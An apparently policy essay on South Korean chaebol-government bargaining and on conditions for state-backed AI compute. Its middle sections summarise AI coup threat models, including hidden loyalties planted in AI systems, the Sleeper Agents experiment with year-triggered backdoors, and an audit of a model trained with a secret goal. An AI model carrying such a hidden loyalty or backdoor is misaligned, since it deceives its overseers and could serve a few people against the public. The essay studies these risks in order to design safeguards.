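In the Gulf, the same man often makes AI policy and chairs the company that carries it out. In South Korea, by contrast, the chaebol families must bargain with politicians they don't control. Presidents have taken money from the groups and even destroyed one, while the groups have won contracts, favourable rules and pardons. Several researchers argue that AI could upset this kind of bargaining, because rulers and owners would need fewer people who can refuse to cooperate.

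### How profits and influence feed each other

*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes a loop in which companies use money to get political power and then use that power to make more money. Zingales calls it the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. Market power drives the loop because a dominant company has more to offer politicians than a small firm in a competitive market does. It also has more to lose, since a populist government or a better-connected rival could take its profits away.

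His most extreme example is the East India Company, which received a 15-year trading monopoly in 1600. It secured renewals through loans to the treasury, lobbying and bribes, and kept part of the monopoly for 233 years.

Zingales thinks a company's influence depends on more than cash. A company can promise officials future jobs, which is more convincing if it is sure to survive and few other employers need the officials' skills. It can also tie its interests to a noble cause and shape its public image as an employer, advertiser or funder of research. A national AI champion could do all of this, since few employers need experts in very large data centres and "AI sovereignty" is an attractive cause. A family that controls a group through a small stake can use the whole group's jobs and investments to gain political influence.

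Companies don't have to spend much to gain political influence. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02 percent of its revenue. Zingales therefore suggests judging companies' power by what they obtain rather than what they spend. This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since a government may give a company what it wants simply because the policy is good. For example, South Korea's special act on AI data centres helps SK but may also help the country.

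Reform can break the loop. Zingales credits American reforms between 1907 and the 1940s, including a ban on corporate donations to federal candidates and tougher competition law, with restoring a balance. In his view, a healthy state is strong enough to enforce rules on companies but not so strong that it can seize their profits at will.

### Losing power in law and keeping it in fact

Democracy does not automatically end an elite's influence. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, distinguish the power that laws give people, such as the vote, from the power they have in fact through money, organisation or force. An elite that loses the first kind has a reason to invest more in the second. In a simplified form of their model:

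chance that the elite gets its way = F(φE − ηD)

E is what the elite spends on influence, and φ is how much influence each unit of spending buys. D is 1 in a democracy and 0 otherwise, and η is the extra power that democracy gives citizens. F converts the difference, φE − ηD, into the probability that the elite wins. The elite spends until one more unit would cost as much as it could expect to gain. If the stakes are the same under both systems, it stops at the same value of φE − ηD. Suppose democracy gives citizens 20 units of power and a billion won buys the elite 2 units. The elite then spends 10 billion won more than it would without democracy and is equally likely to win.

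Acemoglu and Robinson call the result a captured democracy, in which elections continue but economic institutions still favour the elite. The offset can be incomplete if the elite runs out of money, or if a free press and independent prosecutors make bribery riskier, which lowers φ.

The model describes how capture could happen, but not how common it is. South Korea since 1987 fits it only partly. The chaebol kept their economic position after the country became democratic, and it took a financial crisis and the IMF to end their debt guarantees. But changes to company law since 2025 have given outside shareholders new rights without such a crisis, and a fully captured parliament would probably have blocked those changes.

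### The destruction of Kukje

Before South Korea democratized, its government could destroy a large business group almost overnight. Kukje was by some accounts the seventh-largest chaebol, with more than 20 companies and 38,800 employees in 1984. *Legal Change in Post-Authoritarian South Korea* (Kim, 2003) describes how President Chun Doo-hwan's government broke it up.

In December 1984 the finance ministry cut off a kind of short-term credit that Kukje depended on. Chun approved a plan to dismantle the group on 7 February 1985, and the finance minister contacted buyers himself. Two weeks later, staff at Kukje's main bank learned from a ministry press release that their bank was starting the break-up.

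The founder, Yang Jung-mo, believed he had offended Chun by giving too little to foundations Chun favoured and by arriving late at a presidential dinner because of a snowstorm. He also thought Chun blamed him for the ruling party's poor election result in Busan. That last reason can't explain the original decision, because Chun approved the plan five days before the election.

Kukje was also in serious financial trouble, with debts of eight times its equity and a loss of 30.7 billion won in 1984. But its finances do not explain why the ministry acted in secret instead of using bankruptcy law, or why it treated the buyers so generously. Hanil, which took over the shoe business, had 100 billion won of debt cancelled and got 15 years to repay another 150 billion. Chun later faced allegations that he had forced the chaebol to give him $900 million while in office, and after what happened to Kukje,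 few owners would have felt free to refuse.

Yang could not challenge the break-up effectively until South Korea became a democracy. In *Case on the Dissolution of Kukje Group* (1993), eight years after the break-up, the Constitutional Court ruled that the government had acted without any legal basis and had violated his rights. The ruling made a repeat less likely, but Yang still failed to recover most of his companies because another court held that the sales were valid contracts.

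### Bribes, prison and pardons

In the scandal that broke in 2016, a president and a chaebol each had something to offer the other. Samsung had paid for the equestrian training of Choi Soon-sil's daughter and given money to a foundation linked to Choi, a confidante of President Park Geun-hye. Parliament impeached Park that December after weeks of mass protests, and the Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017.

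Korean courts disagreed about whether Samsung's heir, Lee Jae-yong, had bribed the president willingly or under pressure. In 2018 an appeals court said Lee had given in to the president's demands, and suspended his sentence. In January 2021, after the Supreme Court sent the case back, the same court found that he had actively paid about 8.6 billion won in bribes and had implicitly asked for help in taking over the group. It sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. He was paroled within seven months, and President Yoon Suk-yeol pardoned him in August 2022 so that he could help the country through an economic crisis.

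Such pardons are common for the heads of the largest groups.

| Group head | Main offences | Final sentence | Pardon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung Mong-koo, Hyundai Motor | Embezzlement | 3 years, suspended (2008) | 2008 |
| Lee Kun-hee, Samsung | Tax evasion, breach of trust | 3 years, suspended (2009) | 2009 |
| Chey Tae-won, SK | Embezzlement | 4 years (2014) | 2015 |
| Lee Jae-yong, Samsung | Bribery, embezzlement | 2.5 years (2021) | 2022 |

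Presidents usually justified these pardons by the men's importance to the economy, which is close to what Zingales' theory predicts. That justification would be even harder to resist in a country that depends on SK and Samsung for its AI strategy. But the prosecutions had consequences. Chey spent more than two and a half years in prison and Lee about a year and a half, and Park lost the presidency.

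### The merger and its aftermath

Separately from his bribery conviction, Lee faced a criminal case over the 2015 merger of two Samsung companies, Samsung C&T and Cheil Industries. Lee owned about 23 percent of Cheil and no shares in Samsung C&T, so he gained from any exchange ratio that valued Cheil highly. The ratio made him the largest shareholder of the merged company, which is in effect the group's holding company, according to *Samsung chief acquitted in final ruling over 2015 merger*.

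The merger needed two-thirds of the votes cast at Samsung C&T and got 69.5 percent. The state pension fund held about 11 percent of the shares and voted in favour, so the merger would have failed if the fund had opposed it. A court later convicted a former welfare minister of illegally pressuring the fund.

Prosecutors accused Lee of manipulating share prices and accounts to push the merger through. The trial court acquitted him of all 19 charges in February 2024, finding insufficient proof that the merger was an unlawful scheme to strengthen his control. A year later, an appeals court acquitted him of an expanded list of 23 charges. AP's *South Korea's top court upholds acquittal of Samsung's Lee* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals that July.

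On 28 October 2026, the South Korean government accepted an arbitration award to Elliott, an American hedge fund that had held shares in Samsung C&T, according to The Korea Times' *Korea accepts int'l arbitration in favor of Elliott in Samsung merger case* (2026). The arbitrators found that government intervention in Samsung C&T's merger had caused Elliott's losses. The Korea Times' *S. Korea ordered to pay nearly $50 mil. to Elliott* (2026) reports that Elliott was awarded $48.49 million in damages, out of the $770 million it had claimed, and that Elliott calculated the total at about $113 million with interest and costs.

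The next day, a Seoul court rejected a claim by small Korean shareholders against Samsung C&T, Lee and others. The first verdict took six years and eight months, according to 안 (2026), in *삼성물산 소액주주들, 사측·이재용 회장 상대 손배소 패소…6년 8개월만에 1심 결론*. 김 reports that the judges found that the merger was not an improper succession deal and that the exchange ratio was lawful.

These rulings are consistent, because a government can interfere improperly in an otherwise lawful merger. But for now Korean taxpayers will compensate a foreign fund, the Korean shareholders who sued will get nothing, and Lee keeps control of the group. Only foreign investors could use a trade agreement to take the state to arbitration.

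### What connections are worth

Scandals show that favours happen, but not how much they matter. *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions* (Schoenherr, 2019) measures their average effect using the December 2007 election of President Lee Myung-bak. Lee had studied at Korea University's business school and run Hyundai Engineering & Construction. After taking office, he appointed people from both networks to run state-owned firms, which award many public contracts. Among the 42 state firms in the study, the number with a chief executive from Lee's networks rose from 3 to 12.

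Of 630 listed companies, 59 had a chief executive from one of those networks at the time of Lee's nomination. After the election, their public contracts rose by an amount equal to 3 percent of their assets each year. To check that they had not simply become better bidders, Schoenherr compares the same company's contracts with different state firms:

change in contractsᵢⱼ = a + aᵢ + aⱼ + μ × Connectedᵢⱼ + error

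Here i is a private company and j is a state firm. The term aᵢ captures anything that changed the company's business with all state firms, such as a new factory or a policy that helped its industry. The term aⱼ captures changes in the state firm's overall spending. After accounting for both, μ measures the extra increase when the president has appointed a chief to state firm j from the same network as company i's chief. The extra contracts came from exactly those state firms.

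The construction records are evidence against one possible benign explanation, that people know which of their old colleagues are reliable. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often connected companies' contracts had problems after the election.

| Outcome | All contracts of connected companies | Contracts from state firms whose new chief shared the network |
|---|---|---|
| Delays, defects or financial trouble | +10 | +40 |
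| Cost increase after signing | +5 | +20 |

Schoenherr also looks at contracts that state firms signed just before a connected chief arrived. The work on these contracts was no worse than usual, which suggests that the new chiefs did harm mainly by choosing unsuitable companies rather than by supervising them badly. Costs still rose more often than usual, so the new chiefs also seem to have been generous when renegotiating.

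In an earlier version of the paper, Schoenherr (2017) estimates that contracts for companies tied to Lee's networks cost the country 0.41 percent of GDP a year, and that alumni ties in general cost 1.08 percent. He calls these calculations rough. The comparisons between contracts are much more reliable.

The study covers one president with unusually visible business ties, but similar effects appear elsewhere. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) compares Brazilian companies whose favoured candidates narrowly won or lost elections for mayor. Companies whose candidates won became more likely to get public contracts, and their contracts were worth more.

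These results reflect personal ties rather than size, since the connected and unconnected Korean companies were similar in size and profitability. Large groups may still benefit more often, because they employ many of the people governments recruit. Bae Kyung-hoon ran LG AI Research before he became science minister, and the president's first senior secretary for AI, Ha Jung-woo, came from Naver. There is no public evidence that either man favoured his former employer, and the ministry removed Naver from the model tournament. But Schoenherr's findings are a good reason to examine who chairs a selection panel as well as how it scores.

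### Who chose the site of the chip factories

The argument over the new semiconductor cluster shows how hard it is to tell pressure from partnership. In June 2026, President Lee Jae-myung and the heads of Samsung and SK announced the 800 trillion won plan, which includes four memory factories in the southwestern Gwangju and Jeolla region. The plan brings the construction schedule forward from the 2040s to the mid-2030s.

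The southwest votes overwhelmingly for the president's party. Foley & Lardner's *Seoul Bets Big*, a law firm's briefing that draws on press reports, reports that the opposition leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, accused the government of "arm-twisting". Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, argued that letting politicians choose the site first could harm regional balance and competitiveness.

Nobody has published an order or a threat, but the companies' silence is weak evidence that there was none, since they need the government's goodwill for permits, water and electricity. They also stand to gain, because the government has promoted looser ownership rules for SK Hynix as a way to get chip plants built outside the capital region. If there was a bargain, the president got investment that benefits loyal voters, and the chaebol got help with financing and control. This looks much more like Kang's "mutual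 hostages" than like Kukje.

The government would also struggle to build the cluster if the companies withdrew. It has pledged 30 trillion won over 15 years to support the chip industry, less than 4 percent of what the companies are to spend.

### People who can refuse

Even very powerful people have needed others to carry out their decisions. Zingales observes that an autocrat's control of the army depends on soldiers' loyalty and on the rewards the leader can credibly promise. On 3 December 2024, for example, South Korea's President Yoon declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law less than three hours after the declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

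Workers can also refuse to work. Kim reports that labour disputes rose from 276 in 1986 to 3,749 in 1987. Most of the strikes came after the regime had conceded direct presidential elections, so they did not win democracy, but they did force large employers to negotiate with workers whom those employers had been able to ignore.

Suppose a plan to seize power needs 20 commanders, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. If obedient machines replace 15 of them, the chance falls to 41 percent. Real refusals are not independent, because one officer's refusal encourages others. A single refusal also may not stop a coup. Both points make the number of participants matter more, since refusal has more chances to start and spread in a larger plot.

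### Three arguments about AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) apply this reasoning to a sudden seizure of power. They claim that coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, and predict that AI will become able to replace soldiers, officials and technical staff. They identify three ways a few people could exploit this.

The paper "AI-Enabled Coups" concludes that AI could make a coup possible even in an established democracy. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems that obey him personally rather than the law. Someone inside a developer could build a hidden loyalty into its AI systems, which might spread as those systems help to build their successors. Or a small group could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or planning. The plotters could be the leaders of a company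 as well as of a government.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over society as AI replaces them, without anyone plotting to take power. Its premise is that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending, taxes and cooperation. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI, because those that don't will fall behind. As they need people less, votes and consumer choices carry less weight, because people can no longer back them with an effective threat to withdraw cooperation. Losses in one area make others worse. For example, companies without workers can lobby for rules that suit them. The paper argues that humanity could permanently lose influence over its own institutions, and that even the people nominally in charge might lose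 control.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) start from the resource curse, the idea that governments living on oil income invest less in their citizens. This idea is closely related to the theory of rentier states. They predict that AI able to do most human work will become a similar source of income for both governments and companies. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff, then automate more senior jobs. Powerful people would have less reason to fund schools and health care or support a broad middle class, because their income would no longer depend on these.

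| Premise | Which argument needs it | Present basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers and owners have depended on people who could refuse | All three | Strong historical evidence |
| AI will replace most of these people | All three | Evidence for some tasks, otherwise a forecast |
| A few people will control the most capable AI | Mainly coups | Concentrated compute today, exclusive access a forecast |
| Someone can hide a loyalty in an AI system | One route to a coup | Small-scale experiments |
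| Competition will force everyone to automate | Gradual disempowerment | Some evidence, its future strength a forecast |
| Leaders who don't need people will neglect them | Intelligence curse | Disputed evidence from oil states |
| The loss will be permanent | Mainly gradual disempowerment | Forecast |

Experiments on hidden loyalties include *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer can plant a hidden trigger, but a model that pursues one person's interests across many situations without being caught would be much harder to build.

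### How well the arguments apply to national buildouts

A national programme may produce models that give their owners little special power. South Korea's frontier programme aims for a model close to the best Chinese open ones, which anyone can download, so its owner would have nothing like the exclusive lead that Davidson and his co-authors worry about. This is a good objection to the idea that a Korean or Japanese champion could use its model to overpower the state.

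The objection is weaker for routine tasks. Replacing the people who monitor cameras, read messages or process benefit claims requires only an adequate model. *AI-tocracy* finds that facial recognition helped Chinese police contain unrest, and many companies sell that technology. A ruler who already commands the police could gain a lot even from a mediocre model.

Open models give journalists, unions, small companies and opposition parties access to capable AI, which makes exclusive access harder to achieve. They do not make everyone equal, because users with more compute can run more copies. If a chaebol has 50,000 GPUs and a start-up has 1,000, the chaebol can run about 50 times as many copies of the same model. When AI does the work of employees, that resembles having 50 times the staff. Open models therefore shift the source of power from the model to compute, which state-directed buildouts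 concentrate.

Foreign suppliers are another limit. Akimitsu reports that one company does almost 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need. He puts the market concentration index (HHI) at 8,100 for that stage and 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, and argues that the main danger at such chokepoints is losing supply rather than paying higher prices. A ruler who replaced his civil service with AI would need the cooperation of whoever controls these stages for each new generation of chips. South Korea is in a better position than most countries because two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are Korean.

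That leverage works slowly, though. GPUs keep running after an export ban, so a ban would probably come too late to stop a coup that lasts a few days. The leverage could matter more against the gradual changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But foreign governments and companies hold it, and they may not use it on behalf of the people who have lost influence.

Courts and elections have a better record of protecting South Koreans. They removed two presidents in eight years and sent the heads of the two richest chaebol to prison, although pardons softened the result. This is evidence that economic weight does not always win, but it comes from a country where the prosecutors, police officers and soldiers are still people. Court orders have force because officials carry them out, and the arguments about AI concern what happens when AI systems controlled by someone else replace those officials.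 The declaration of martial law in December 2024 supports both sides, since democracy survived, but partly because soldiers and police hesitated to carry out their orders.

The claim that leaders will neglect people they don't need is open to the same dispute as the claim that oil wealth harms democracy. Norway became rich from oil without becoming a dictatorship or neglecting its citizens, probably because it was already a stable democracy. South Korea would also start with working elections and courts. But Norway is only a partial test, because its government still needs most Norwegians to work and pay taxes. No modern state has been able to do without nearly all of its people, so there is no direct evidence of how such a state would behave.

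AI also shifts a government's dependence on other people more than it removes it. A ministry that replaces 10,000 officials with software no longer risks a strike by its staff, but it now depends on the company that runs the data centre. Similarly, if a growing share of public revenue comes from two chipmakers, Samsung and SK, instead of millions of wage earners, ministers have more reason to listen to the companies and less reason to listen to the wage earners. In a country like South Korea, automation could therefore strengthen the conglomerates against both citizens and the state well before any AI is capable enough to support a coup.

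## Conditions that can be attached to state-backed compute

A government that gives a company chips, money or permits can attach conditions, and it has the most bargaining power before it hands anything over. South Korea has tried several kinds of conditions since 2025 and dropped some when no company would bid. The European Union, the United States, India, Japan and Singapore have tried others.

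Grant conditions bind only the compute that a grant pays for, and companies plan to buy about 81 percent of South Korea's planned 260,000 GPUs themselves, according to 한 (2026), in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야*. But those companies also want permits and tax relief, and the government could attach conditions to these. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* reports that the government raised the investment tax credit for AI data centres from 1–10 percent to 15–25 percent. If just a tenth of the 550 trillion won in the first phase of the data-centre plan qualified at 15 percent, the relief would be worth about 8 trillion won, more than five times what the government spent on its own first 13,000 GPUs.

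### Published scores and blind trials

If a ministry publishes its criteria before a contest and every score afterwards, losing applicants can find mistakes and outsiders can look for favouritism. South Korea's published criteria for allocating time on the state's GPUs are technological and social impact, contribution to the AI ecosystem, and the applicant's ability and readiness, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. Criteria this broad leave the judges a lot of freedom, so publishing them achieves little unless the scores are public too. In the model tournament, the ministry released the full scores only after Motif asked for them.

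In a blind trial, users compare answers without knowing which company's model wrote them. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena works this way, and companies have found ways to exploit it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and a company publishes only the best result, that result will be about two standard errors too high by chance. A government can prevent this by allowing each team one entry. It also has to remove company names from the answers, since users can identify the maker of many models by asking them.

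Blind trials would have been easy to add to the August 2026 round and would have settled the suspicion that famous names had an advantage. They don't stop officials from writing the criteria to suit a favoured applicant, but fixing the criteria before anyone applies makes that harder.

### Capacity for universities and small firms

A government can also reserve part of a cluster for users who could not outbid a large company. In South Korea's first call for applications to use its state-owned GPUs, 514 applicants asked for 13,712 GPUs and the ministry granted 4,224, according to DigitalToday. Universities got 62 percent of these, companies 30 percent and research institutes 7 percent. For a separate pool of about 2,000 rented GPUs, the ministry reserved at least 1,060 for industry and 960 for research in advance. It also set aside 30 percent of the research track for early-career researchers,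 DigitalToday reports.

Even a published share for small firms can be tiny. Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre (NSCC) gives small firms and start-ups 2.5 percent of the time on its H100 GPUs and none on its newer H200s, according to its *Strategic Resource Allocation Policy, Pricing*. In South Korea, ministries received about 3,000 state GPUs for their own projects, and the ministry for small businesses passed on 264 to small manufacturers and start-ups, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of SMEs and Startups to Supply 264 GPUs*.

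The European Union had chosen 19 sites for its "AI factories" by October 2025. These are public supercomputing centres that give start-ups and small firms free computing time for AI work. Firms can get up to 50,000 GPU hours through a fast-track application, while larger awards require a fuller competition. The fast-track limit is plenty for adapting an existing model, but far below the roughly 2.7 million GPU hours used to train SK Telecom's first tournament model.

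The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, mainly serves academic researchers. An official task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot instead relied on existing agency budgets and on computing time and credits donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The pilot gave researchers computing resources that many universities could not afford. However, the companies can stop donating, and researchers who learn on their tools may become their customers.

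### What happens to the time nobody uses

The rule for idle reserved time can matter as much as the size of the reservation. Suppose a company hosts 10,000 GPUs and must keep 30 percent for small users, who use only half of that share. The other 1,500 reserved GPUs stand idle, which adds up to 13.1 million GPU-hours a year. Each GPU-hour rents for 3,000 won and costs only 1,000 won, for electricity and staff, because somebody has already paid for the chips.

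If the idle time returns to the host, the host can make about 26 billion won a year by renting it out. The host then profits whenever a small user gives up, so it has a reason to make the application form longer and the technical support worse.

An independent agency could auction the idle time each month, pay the host its running costs and set aside the remaining revenue for small users. At an average price of 2,500 won an hour, this would leave 19.7 billion won a year, enough to employ almost 200 engineers at 100 million won each. The money may help small users more than extra computing time would, since they often lack the staff or data to use the time they already have.

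| Rule for idle time | GPUs used by small users | GPUs controlled by the host | GPUs used by other bidders | Money for small users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the host | 1,500 | 8,500 | 0 | None |
| Auction, host wins | 1,500 | 8,500 | 0 | 19.7 billion won |
| Auction, host may not bid | 1,500 | 7,000 | 1,500 | Up to 19.7 billion won |

An auction open to the host therefore transfers money but leaves the host in control of the compute. Excluding the host probably lowers the price somewhat. The agency would also need to exclude the host's affiliates, and to limit how much one bidder can buy to keep another large group from buying all of it.

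In South Korea, only 51.8 percent of the 10,104 GPUs that the government had allocated to 215 projects were in use in September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. The roughly 4,870 unused GPUs were more than six times as many as Motif had. Yet applicants in the first call had requested over three times the number available. Their requests were a poor guide to what they could use, and a project can hold GPUs for months while it prepares its data.

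### Equal terms and a separate operator

Equal terms mean a host offers rivals the same price, waiting time and technical quality that its own developers get. India does this for price. Its national programme asked cloud companies to bid for each type of chip and admitted others that agreed to match the lowest price. The government then pays up to 40 percent of an approved user's bill. A start-up can choose among more than a dozen suppliers, so no single host can shut it out.

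Even with many suppliers, one can provide a large share of the compute. The Indian company Yotta offered about half of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round. A price rule does not prevent delays, so the government could require hosts to publish waiting times and interrupted jobs separately for affiliated and unaffiliated users.

South Korea's National AI Computing Center, a planned public-private facility at Haenam in the southwest, has much looser rules. Its September 2025 tender let the private partners set services and prices freely, though the judges considered what they offered small users. The ministry has promised discounts and vouchers but has not published the criteria for them, according to *정부, 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 할인 기준·공공성 확보 장치 '비공개'* (김, 2026). Without those criteria, a start-up can't tell whether it has been overcharged.

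A stricter condition, separation, bars companies that sell models from running the cloud. Public computing centres, which have no commercial model to protect, host the EU's AI factories. The Center in Haenam lacks this separation. Its largest shareholder, Samsung SDS, sells AI services to businesses, and Naver Cloud, which owns 26.1 percent, trains its own models.

Britain's experience with telephone lines suggests partial separation may not be enough. From 2006 BT ran its local network through a separate division, Openreach, which had to serve rival companies on equal terms. Ten years later the regulator, Ofcom, concluded that Openreach still had an incentive to favour BT, and BT agreed to make it a legally separate company under BT's ownership. But fully separating a cloud from model development could delay the discovery of faults, because the engineers who train models on a cluster are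 often the first to find them. For the Center, a reasonable minimum would be an independent scheduler and a rule barring Naver staff from seeing what competitors run.

### Releasing the model's weights

A government can require a developer to publish its model's weights. This condition needs little enforcement afterwards, because nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. South Korea required the tournament teams to release their models but let each team choose a licence. *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?* (Kim, 2026) compares the terms.

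| Developer | May others use it commercially? | May others sell an adapted copy? |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Yes | Yes, with standard notices |
| Upstage | Yes | Yes, under the Solar name |
| LG AI Research | Yes | Only with LG's agreement |

Under LG's terms, a small firm would need LG's permission to adapt the model for hospitals and sell them the result. LG spent its own money too, so an unrestricted licence for everything might be unfair. Kim suggests a sensible compromise in which obligations would grow with the amount of public support and ministries would have a permanent right to keep using any version they have deployed.

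A developer can also comply with a release condition by releasing an old or small model and keeping a better one to itself. The contract should therefore specify which version must be released and by what date. Japan avoids much of this problem by keeping the rights to Noetra's main model. Unrestricted release also has a drawback, because foreign competitors and criminals get the same model.

### Withdrawal and expiry

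Park Chung-hee's officials could cut off support to a company that missed its export target. The modern equivalent is to take back GPUs that a recipient isn't using. The Korean ministry has had this power from the start and plans to use it when it supplies 16,832 GPUs in 2027, according to *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분* (이, 2026). The autumn figures suggest that it had not used this power nearly enough. *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026) reports that 70 percent of the GPUs in one support programme were running at less than half their capacity.

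Utilisation is easy to fake, since a user can keep a GPU busy with pointless calculations. Judging teams by utilisation also penalises a careful team that stops to fix its data. Officials would do better to consider both utilisation and results the applicant promised in advance, such as a released model or outside customers who pay.

Expiry dates require recipients to reapply, so officials can let support lapse instead of having to cancel it. South Korea's first call limited projects to 12 months. Japan supports model developers in separate cycles and chose 16 new projects for the fourth in June 2026, according to METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026). But the East India Company's monopoly also had an expiry date, and the company paid for renewals for more than two centuries. Each renewal should therefore be a new competition in which the current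 recipient gets no points for already having the hardware.

That works only if users and the state can leave a provider. A start-up may build its product around one cloud's databases and tools during a free year, then find that moving costs more than paying the full price. From 12 January 2027, the EU will bar cloud providers from charging customers for switching. Kim proposes that Korea's GPU contracts go further by requiring standard file formats and obliging the host to help until the work runs elsewhere.

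### What the public owns

The Center's ownership terms show how much a government may have to concede. The original plan gave public bodies 51 percent of the operating company and required private partners to use Korean chips for half of the Center's capacity by 2030. It included a put option that let the public bodies make the private partners buy back the public shares with a guaranteed return. No company bid in either of two tenders in 2025. The government then cut the public stake to below 30 percent and dropped the chip requirement and the put option, and a consortium led by Samsung SDS became the only bidder.

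| Owner | Share of the Center's operating company |
|---|---|
| Samsung SDS | 30% |
| Public bodies | 29% |
| Naver Cloud | 26.1% |
| Other members | 14.9% |

These figures come from 장 (2026), in *[단독] 국가AI컴퓨팅센터, 닻 올렸다…초대 대표에 삼성SDS 재무통 안정태 선임*, which also reports that the first chief executive was the finance chief of Samsung SDS until last year. Samsung SDS and Naver together hold a majority. The public stake is slightly too small to block a change that needs two-thirds of the votes, if all shareholders vote. The shareholders' agreement may give the state a veto over some decisions, but Kim notes that neither those rights nor the number of public directors is known.

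The public side paid 116 billion won for its shares, less than 5 percent of the project's 2.5 trillion won cost. The company also plans to borrow more than 2 trillion won, according to DigitalToday's *National AI computing centre to get public growth fund investment*. If state banks provide those loans, it could be better to attach conditions to the loans than to the shares. A bank can raise the interest rate when the Center fails to deliver reserved capacity, regardless of how the Center's shareholders vote. The loan contract should state the reserved capacity as both a percentage and a minimum number of GPUs, because officials told Money Today (2026) that the planned 15,000 GPUs are a target that may change.

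Owning shares gives the public part of the profit, but it also gives the state mixed motives. If the Center grants small users 10 billion won in discounts, its public shareholders bear 2.9 billion of the cost and the private ones 7.1 billion. Both would earn more if the Center charged full price. Kim also reports that the National Growth Fund has approved an investment in Upstage, one of the three teams the science ministry is still judging. Different officials make the two decisions, but taxpayers would now lose money if Upstage lost.

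Tunnelling can also reduce a payment set as a share of profits, for example if Samsung SDS overcharges the Center for services. A share of revenue is harder to evade because inflated costs don't reduce it, but the company has to pay it even in years when it makes a loss.

### The Future Response Fund

South Korea also uses taxes to share some of the gains from AI. Parliament passed the Future Response Fund Act on 2 December 2026 by 158 votes to 95, with nine abstentions, according to 이데일리's *[속보]미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026). The fund, which English-language reports also call the Future Fund, will spend tax revenue from the chip boom on advanced industries, young people, regional development and education. Of its initial 201.5 trillion won, 39.2 trillion is tax revenue above official forecasts, The Korea Herald reports.

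The opposition People Power Party wanted the extra revenue to repay government debt, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The final Act allows the government to use the fund's spare money for that.

The Korea Herald's *[Editorial] Future fund's misuse* (2026) called the fund a piggy bank for the government, citing an estimate by parliament's budget office that nearly half of the proposed 2027 spending on the four areas would go to recurring programmes, including child allowances. That complaint is fair for a fund meant for long-term investment, but if the aim is to share the gains from AI, a child allowance reaches far more people than a stake in a data centre.

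A tax avoids a hard negotiation because companies can't decline it the way they declined to bid for the Center. But the revenue depends on a few chipmakers, and the windfall may disappear from 2029, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains beyond the tech sector* (2026). The Act also gives citizens no say over who controls the compute. The government planned to pay for its 4.7 trillion won frontier programme from the fund, which would return some of the money to a large AI developer.

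### Checks on political misuse

Most of these conditions restrain companies. A government could meet all of them and still use the compute to watch its opponents, so it also needs limits on itself.

One condition is keeping a log of who used large amounts of compute, for how long and on whose authority. Kim points out that cloud operators already record the hours each project receives and uses. The main choice is the threshold for logging. If the log covered only jobs above a million GPU hours, it would include SK Telecom's training run but miss 100 GPUs used to read citizens' messages for a year, which would total 876,000 hours. A log meant to detect surveillance therefore has to add up each customer's total use, including running finished models. An agency could still split its work among several hosts, unless they all report to the same place.

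That place should be outside the government's control. South Korea's national auditor answers to the president, so a body that reports to parliament would be a better choice. A statute is also safer than an executive order. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

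Auditors can look for hidden loyalties in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A government that pays for a model can require the developer to give auditors that access. The result is encouraging but limited, because the teams knew there was something to find, and a determined insider might hide a loyalty better. Auditors also need to check the version in use, since a developer could submit a clean model and deploy a different one.

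Conditions can also divide control so that no single official can reassign thousands of GPUs. Suppose three bodies review each request, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of approving an improper request and a 90 percent chance of approving a proper one.

| Approval needed from | Improper requests approved | Proper requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 30% | 90% |
| Two of three | 22% | 97% |
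| All three | 3% | 73% |

Requiring approval from two of three bodies stops more improper requests than relying on one body, and it also stops fewer proper ones. Requiring all three to approve stops nearly every improper request but also more than a quarter of the proper ones, so it makes sense only for the most dangerous uses, such as giving security agencies a large share of the cluster. These figures assume that the bodies decide independently. If the president appoints all three, they may protect little better than one.

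### Cost, delay and lost scale

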